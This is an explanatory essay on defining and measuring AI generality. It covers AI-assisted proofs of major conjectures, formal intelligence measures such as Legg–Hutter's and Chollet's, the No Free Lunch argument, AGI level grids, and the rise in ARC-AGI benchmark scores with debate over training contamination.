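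The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge announced the proof on November 20. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and directed the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. He says that by the end Claude was far ahead of him in a part of number theory he had not mastered. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it on November 21.

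Some months of rapid progress had led up to this, but it would have been hard to predict from that progress. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, and Claude had earlier raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis. Anthropic thus sensibly avoided the first-step fallacy, while leaving open the possibility that Claude would help find a proof by other means.

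Both results are harder to credit to the machine alone than winning at chess was, because people chose the problems. Alpöge also contributed mathematical ideas, so the Riemann proof is best described as joint work. OpenAI's researchers seem to have contributed less mathematics. They decided where to direct the agents, and their later prompts drew on results the agents had found themselves.

There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI's model benefited from other people's work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems, and Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they used Codex extensively. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of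 its products helped improve its models. Even if that happened, the pair's result concerned the Euler equations with an outside force, so the agents would still have had to get from there to Navier–Stokes.

There are good reasons to doubt that a machine needs general intelligence to prove such theorems. A checked proof is as clear a result as checkmate, so mathematics is unusually well suited to trying a huge number of approaches. If one agent in a thousand produces a good idea, and the system can recognise and check it, the other 999 do little harm.

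OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. With 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens each, roughly the length of a hundred novels. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. McCarthy's remark about computation and understanding could apply here too.

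The form of the proofs also suggests that the machines reached them by a different route from people. A mathematician who finds a proof can normally explain it. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and was not readable. Buckmaster told Scientific American that the models' English explanation of the Euler result was also barely readable, although Lean had confirmed the proof. Human experts have, however, worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). An unreadable proof is still a proof, but it leaves open whether the system that found it has the wider understanding that a human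 author would have.

Still, the premise is more plausible for this kind of mathematics than it was for chess. A chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves, and its engineers can write down in advance what makes a position good. Someone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis has no such list and may have to invent intermediate statements, bring in tools from a distant part of mathematics, and judge whether an approach is promising long before Lean can confirm anything. A large budget helps only if the system proposes sensible steps often enough to be worth checking.

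The more important difference is that nobody has built a narrow system that does research mathematics as well as Deep Blue played chess. Deep Blue refuted the claim that chess requires general intelligence because it could only play chess. Claude is a general-purpose language model that also writes code and holds conversations. OpenAI's agents searched through text, wrote programs and exchanged 2.7 million messages to produce their proof, though the company's announcement gives no results for the internal model on tasks outside mathematics. The 2026 proofs therefore don't refute the claim that this kind of work requires general intelligence, but they don't establish it either, because a narrow system might do the same work later.

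Training a system on mathematics and very little else would test whether research mathematics requires general intelligence. If the system proved theorems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis but was helpless at everything else, research mathematics would be like chess and Go, and critics would be right to stop treating it as a test of general intelligence. If repeated attempts failed while broadly trained models kept succeeding, the premise would become much more credible. Until someone runs that experiment, the other work Claude can do is better evidence of its generality than its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mainly shows how capable it is in mathematics.

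## Generality as success across many tasks

The simplest way to judge a system's generality is by the range of tasks it succeeds at, regardless of how. This requires deciding which tasks count and how much weight each one gets, and most of the disagreement comes from those two decisions.

### Counting every possible task

The most ambitious proposal counts every task that a computer could set. It comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the term AGI, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a sum over environments:

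Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, and the reward defines the goal. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a right guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. An agent that kept count of the results could notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

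V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, which limits how much any one environment can add to the sum. The sum covers all such environments that a computer program can describe, including chess, arithmetic, mazes and infinitely many others that nobody has thought of.

The remaining term sets each environment's weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a program for a random string of the same length has to include almost all of it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million.

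Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that expects simple patterns likewise scores higher.

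Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It would collect nearly all the reward available in chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to write down. If they took 1,000, chess would have a weight of about 10^(−301), and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. A very basic learning program would do better. Suppose it records which actions have earned rewards, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It can exploit some regularity in almost any environment, though it misses others, such as rewards for doing the opposite of what it did last time. A version with a longer memory would exploit that pattern too, and should score higher.

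These rankings are sensible, but the weighting has odd consequences. It gives almost no weight to Deep Blue's chess, but also almost none to medicine, law or any other complicated activity. An agent could outscore a person by exploiting a few additional trivial patterns, while being useless at anything people want done. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that people don't have much universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing the senses.

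*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The preference for simple environments is in effect an assumption about which problems matter, and someone who expects to face complicated ones has little reason to make it. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed amount, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But K is in the exponent, so a shift of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold, which can change which of two agents scores higher.

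No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. A practical intelligence test can use only a finite sample of environments, and Legg and Veness tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

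### The No Free Lunch theorem

If every possible problem counted equally, no learning method would be better than any other. This is the learning counterpart of the No Free Lunch theorem for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

Suppose a learner sees the first three digits of a row of ones and zeros, 1, 1, 1, and has to predict the fourth. The full row could be 1111 or 1110. A learner that expects patterns to continue gets the first one right, and a learner that expects them to break gets the second one right. If both rows count equally, each learner is right half the time. The same is true whatever the first three digits are, so a learner loses on some problems whatever it gains on others.

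Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that there is no such thing as general learning without a choice of problems. On this account, calling a system general is incomplete without also specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use.

The theorem does not show that all systems are equally general in practice, because hardly any of the problems it covers ever come up. For example, suppose a rule gives a yes or a no for each combination of ten yes-or-no facts. There are 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. Fewer than one in 16 million can be described in under 1,000 bits. Nearly all the rest are close to random lists of answers, with no pattern to learn. A learner can do well on the rules that have patterns and correspondingly worse on the others without anyone noticing.

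The theorem came up in a public argument in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. LeCun had called general intelligence "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that human brains and AI foundation models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

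In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, and that it seems general to people because they can't see their own blind spots. They would rather judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks.

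Both sides rely on extreme tasks and conditions. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, since even a cheap laptop could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nothing could do well on all possible problems, but a standard that nothing can meet doesn't help us compare systems. On the tasks that people come across, a person is far more general than Deep Blue, and the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't show otherwise.

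Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a general system stop counting as one. The proof replaces part of the mix with a task that the system fails. But that part has to be large enough to push the system's failure rate above the limit set by the definition. If the limit is 5% and the system fails 1% of tasks, a critic would have to replace about 4% of the mix. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system is already at the limit.

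### Levels and degrees

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) takes a more practical approach and sorts systems into a grid. The rows are levels of performance, mostly relative to skilled adults. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The example systems in the grid are from 2023.

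| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks on command | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
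| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None yet |

On the grid, AlphaGo was far ahead of ChatGPT in performance but far behind it in breadth. To reach a level in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programming but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues put them at level 1. However, the grid doesn't include a list of tasks, so two people could agree on how well a model does each task and still put it on different levels. Burnell and colleagues, whose later framework builds on the grid, say that existing benchmarks don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

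The grid is also limited by having only two columns. An assistant that can write, test and document software in dozens of programming languages is much broader than AlphaGo and much narrower than a chatbot, but it has to share a column with one of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column in the middle, for systems that do diverse and complex tasks across several domains.

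Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out five degrees of generality, from the most specialised systems to fully general ones. Lassiter and Bent's survey of ways to evaluate agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), presents this scale as an answer to the two-way split between narrow and general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality separately from an agent's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its surroundings. They also note that an agent's ratings can vary greatly with its environment and tools, even when the underlying model stays the same. A generality rating therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up.

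A scale with more degrees is finer, but someone still has to decide how to count tasks. A program that translates between any two of 100 languages could be doing one task or, if each direction counts separately, 9,900. Chess and shogi could be one domain or two. The result of any measure that counts tasks or domains depends on how they are divided.

### How success varies with difficulty

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a metric that arranges tasks by difficulty rather than by domain. It treats a system as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. A system that solves some very hard problems but fails at easy ones has low generality, whatever the subjects are. This metric suits machines well because, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes, some AI systems do better at complex problems than at simple ones, which is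 unlikely with people.

The metric starts from a curve that shows what share of the items a system solves at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is the system's capability, Ψ. The average difficulty of the items it solves is H. These give the spread, S, which measures how far the system's successes are from a clean cut-off:

S = √((2H − Ψ) × Ψ)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, the average difficulty H of the items it solves is exactly half of Ψ, so 2H − Ψ is zero and so is the spread. If it fails easy items and solves harder ones instead, H rises, the spread grows and generality falls.

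The next table compares four imaginary systems on items with difficulties from 0 to 10. All four have a capability of 5 and get half of the items right if the items are evenly distributed.

| Solved from 0 to 5 | Solved from 5 to 10 | Average difficulty H | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.5 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0% | 2.5 | 0 | Unbounded |
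| 0% | 100% | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

These systems would have the same average score, but they are very different to work with. Anyone who knows how hard a problem is can predict exactly whether the system with unbounded generality will solve it. For the system that solves half the items at every level of difficulty, knowing the difficulty doesn't help predict success. The last system solves only the harder items, so its successes would badly mislead people about what else it could do.

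Spread is measured in the same units as difficulty, so scores from different tests are not directly comparable. To make them comparable, Hernández-Orallo's team also defined a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 for a system whose success cuts off cleanly at some difficulty and 0 for a system that does equally well at every difficulty.

The team tried the metric on people, animals and machines. In one test, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, trying to collect as many dots as possible. Their normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they failed more on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so the people who reached the hardest mazes were no more consistent than the rest.

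In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the type they were built for but missed simple series of other types. Their capability was narrow in the same way as Deep Blue's, but within what looks like a single task.

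A comparison of object recognition used results from 1,472 people, five macaques and six types of neural network, all shown distorted pictures for a tenth of a second. People were the most capable and the most general. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques always scored above 60%, but none of the networks did. These networks date from before 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. On a set of simple interactive tasks, however, machines were more general than people.

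Ten rats had to pick out a new smell from among as many as 72. Most of the rats had low generality, and their success rate fell only slightly as the number of smells grew. Researchers commonly score this test as if a rat remembers every smell up to some limit and then starts to fail. That assumption was probably wrong for this task, and an average score would not have revealed the problem.

All these results depend on how difficulty is measured. The team tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. They measured each flower's difficulty first by the share of the ten most similar flowers that belong to another species, and then by the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify it. The programs and their answers were the same both times, but the most general program was a kind of decision tree on the first scale and a support vector machine, which works quite differently,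 on the second.

Even stretching the difficulty scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system solves every item from 0 to 5 and a fifth of those from 5 to 10, while another solves half of the easier items and none of the harder ones. Their generality scores are 0.5 and 0.4. Stretching the harder range to run from 5 to 15 changes neither the order of the items nor which ones each system solves, but it lowers the first system's generality to 0.25 and leaves the second's at 0.4. The second system now ranks as more general, although it solves fewer easy items and no hard ones.

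This kind of stretching doesn't affect a perfect cut-off, but changing the order of the items can. A machine that multiplies enormous numbers but miscounts the objects in a picture looks erratic on a scale based on what people find hard, and might look orderly on one based on computing time. In the extreme case, ranking items by whether the system solves them would make every system perfectly general. The metric is therefore informative only if the difficulty scale doesn't depend on the system being tested.

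### Who chooses the tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, they say, but generality can be defined simply as a model's expected performance on a task drawn from some set of tasks. This definition doesn't require a fixed list of key tasks or a hidden property that explains success. They also show that models' rankings on the ARC-AGI puzzles differ from their rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. That is a reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of general usefulness, although popularity with users isn't the same as usefulness either.

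This definition is practical because ordinary statistics apply to it. If the test tasks are a random sample, the error in estimating a model's average score falls roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves the error. Adding thousands of questions on the same five tasks reduces the error much less, because the extra questions don't show how the model would do on other tasks.

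Dhar and colleagues accept that an average is not enough, since models with the same average can fail on quite different items, and they adopt the idea of spread from Hernández-Orallo's team. But their formula differs from the team's in that it measures how widely a system's successes are scattered around their own average difficulty, which penalises broad success. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 10 would have a generality of 0.11, compared with 0.31 for one that stopped at 5. One that solved only the items between 9 and 10 would score higher than both, at about 3.5. The 2021 formula doesn't have this problem, and the case for preferring generality to intelligence doesn't depend on which formula is used.

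The more serious difficulty is that someone still has to choose the tasks. Suppose one model scores 90% in mathematics, 90% in programming and 30% in understanding pictures, and another scores 70% in all three. Both average 70%. Adding a physics test on which the first scores 90% and the second 70% puts the first ahead, 75% to 70%. Adding instead a second picture test, with the same scores as the first, puts the second model ahead, 70% to 60%. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses this as the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially alter how methods rank.

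Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that when AGI means outperforming people across tasks, whoever claims to have achieved it often gets to pick the tasks, so the verdict "can be engineered by curating the benchmark". For example, a company could leave out the tests on which its model doesn't beat people, then truthfully report that the model beats them on 40 tests out of 40.

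This objection has little force when a current language model is compared with Deep Blue, because almost any reasonable set of tasks would show that the language model is more general. The choice of tasks matters much more in comparisons between two language models, or between a model and a person, because each side does better on many tasks. Repeating such a comparison with several different sets of tasks is a useful way to check whether the verdict changes.

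Aguilera Briones proposes that a definition of AGI should specify its domains in advance, and that anyone who changes them after seeing a system's results should declare the change. This would prevent the most obvious kind of manipulation, but a list written beforehand in good faith can still be narrow, and developers can train for anything on a published list. Alternatively, Aguilera Briones allows a definition to require success under conditions for which nobody prepared the system, which tests its ability to handle something new as well as the range of what it can already do.

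## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that skill at known tasks is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase it by building knowledge into a system or giving it enough practice. Deep Blue's engineers wrote a great deal of chess knowledge into its evaluation function. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. Both programs became very good at chess, but their skill mostly reflects the knowledge or practice their developers gave them.

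Developers can also give a system skill at a long list of tasks, one at a time, without making it any better at the next task. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a general system is one that can learn a wide range of new tasks from little practice.

### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, the measure is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

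Skill is the level the system reaches at a task. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that information, or roughly the share of the solution that the simplest rule fitting the practice material would leave out. Chollet defines priors, experience and generalization difficulty using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, as Legg and Hutter did for their weights. The full version also averages over different courses of practice and lets the evaluator weight some tasks more than others.

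Suppose two programs learn a new board game and both then win 90% of their games against club players, so each has a skill of 0.9. Each starts with a tenth of the knowledge it needs. The first gets another fifth of that knowledge from a few dozen games, and the second gets four-fifths from ten million games. If generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, the first program scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5, and the second scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.5.

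The real gap would probably be wider, because a program that has practised nearly every situation has less to work out. If that lowers the second program's generalization difficulty to 0.1, its score falls to 0.1. A program whose practice covered every possible position would score zero, however well it played.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real system. As a practical alternative, Chollet designed a test that keeps priors and experience low for everyone, so that differences in results mostly reflect differences in learning. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts the whole project and has never heard of anyone measuring generalization.

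### From puzzles to games

That test is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every black area fully enclosed by green lines has turned yellow. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it is supposed to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what counts as an object or as being inside something.

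The score, however, is the percentage of puzzles solved. It reflects efficient learning only if developers have not given their systems much built-in knowledge or practice on similar puzzles, and they soon gave them both. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The 2025 winner trained a small model on synthetic puzzles.

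A low-budget experiment comes closer to what Chollet had in mind. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. The released version of o3 had scored 41% at one setting, on a different set of puzzles, after training on vastly more data. Even allowing for a design that suits grids, Vakde's network learns ARC puzzles far more efficiently than o3. But it can do nothing else, so efficient learning is a sign of generality only if it extends to a wide range of tasks.

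ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the original.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

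If the people who completed a level needed a median of *h* actions and the AI needed *a*, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. People who got stuck don't affect *h*. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished.

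This is closer to Chollet's measure than a count of solved puzzles is, because each action gives the system experience with the new task. But the scoring doesn't account for what the system learned in training or how much computing it does between actions.

### The scores

*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treated o3's April 2025 result as evidence that AGI was not very near. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026. The table's November results, including this one, are those Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

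| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested when it launched ARC-AGI-3.

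The two setups differ in how much information the model retains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The adapted setup also keeps the private reasoning that the model generates before each reply, and condenses the history when a conversation gets long.

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI points out in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Since Astra, ARC Prize has reported both scores.

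The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same help. The adapted setup is probably fairer for comparing a model with people, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Most of GPT-6 Astra's difficulty seems to have been with memory. On the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort, well above its best result on the standard setup.

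At its maximum setting with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected machines that solved the games to need many more actions than people. People were still much cheaper. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

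### What the rise shows

Much of the rise in scores on the older puzzles probably came from training on similar ones. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the benchmark or any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material, intentionally or not.

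A developer can do this on a very large scale by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that worked and repeating the process. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the private test are likely to be very unfamiliar to the model. It still has to work out the answers, because it has not memorised them. But the improvement may not extend far beyond coloured grids, so a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of a general gain in learning.

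The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because its designers tried to prevent this. They released only 25 games and kept 110 private, and the private ones are harder and mostly work differently. They also checked each new game against the others, and counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

A laboratory could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. ARC Prize tries to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it cannot see a commercial model's training data.

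Engineering aimed at a test's format can raise scores. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, the software that connects a model to a test, after seeing three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

The contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware also shows that a team can get a high score with a much smaller model if it builds the whole system around the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winning scores as 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 track's public leaderboard using one graphics processor. In this entry, a compressed open-weight language model tests its guesses with short runs of actions and keeps files of the rules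 it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits many complementary design choices rather than any one idea. These scores come from a different set of hidden games, so they don't show how the entries rank against Astra. Frieder's entry also depends on a general language model, so it isn't narrow in the way that Deep Blue was.

OpenAI's models had no such strategies written for them in either of ARC Prize's setups. In its notes, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects, controls and plans. Marcus, a prominent critic of the field's claims, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model looks like a real advance. Marcus thinks the key question is how robustly it can model a new environment, and expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported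 that the model's successor got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but that users complained about its failures.

It is also unclear which ability improved. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. A model receives a picture as thousands of numbers, so part of the rise could come from reading grids better. ARC Prize had rejected this explanation in the spring, arguing that Opus 4.6 could play some games well with the right harness. But the Duke harness let the model run code on its record of past frames, which may have made up for poor perception.

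A developer could test this most directly by training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like material and one without, and comparing them on the private games. If both did about equally well, targeting would not explain the rise. An easier check is to change the colour code or the shape of the grid, which should make little difference to a system that learns the rules afresh.

*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can use the rule it inferred in closely related problems. Transfer experiments, which look for improvement on quite different tasks, would be more informative. Outside researchers can do only some of this testing. *Schema* (2026) ran its system on the 25 public games and two other benchmarks because the private games are not available for general academic use. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress towards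 AGI.

Both explanations are probably right on present evidence. Targeted training probably accounts for more of the rise on ARC-AGI-2, and a real gain in learning for more of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Even that gain is limited, because a model that works out a game keeps what it has learned in its notes and conversation history, and its parameters don't change. Unless someone saves the notes, the model has to learn the game again next time, whereas a person usually remembers it the following week. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

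### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a list of skills, but object to calling it general. In their February 2026 paper, they argue against two reasons for thinking that people are general. The first is that an ordinary adult can do many different things. They reply that these are the things people happen to need, and that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine. They reply that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution. Their examples of people's limits include chess, at which programs are better than Carlsen, and echolocation, at which some animals far surpass people.

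The second answer is less convincing than the first. Driving and reading are too recent for evolution to have selected people for them, yet most people can learn both. Goldfeder and colleagues could say that these skills draw on older ones, such as vision and planning. That is true, but it means a specialised set of abilities can support a very wide range of new skills.

They want the field to replace AGI with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's proposal, but Chollet wants to benchmark machines against human intelligence, and they see no reason to treat human performance as the target.

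They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. When resources are limited, a system that uses them all on one task can usually do it better than a system that divides them among several, and training on several tasks at once can make performance on each of them worse. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the structures of proteins. They write that the AI used for this work should not be the same one that folds laundry.

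AlphaFold is a good example of specialisation, but in research mathematics the leading results of 2026 have so far come from broadly trained models. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this, since a large model may use different specialised parts for different problems. Such a model would still be general in the sense that one system does many things.

One reply to the proposal is that many people already use "general" to mean fast learning over a wide range of tasks. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition included learning to handle problems that were unknown when the system was built, and ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has to cover every human task and more, so it demands more breadth than most definitions of AGI. A program that learned one kind of puzzle in a minute but could learn nothing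 else wouldn't meet that definition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "general", although the advice not to use people as the standard would change which tests researchers build.

Learning speed is also hard to measure. A system that has practised similar tasks will learn the next one quickly, so a developer can use extra training to raise speed, just as it can to raise skill. Chollet's measure accounts for this by counting priors and experience, but a simple measure of speed does not. The result also depends on the unit. AlphaZero went from random play to a superhuman level at chess in less than a day, so it learned in far less time than any grandmaster, but it needed far more games.

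## Comparing machines with human mental abilities

Chollet's measure concentrates on one ability, learning. Another way to judge generality is to test machines on each of the main mental abilities that people have. This gives evaluators a principled way to choose what to test, because psychologists drew up the usual list of abilities to describe people, and no AI company chose its contents to suit a product.

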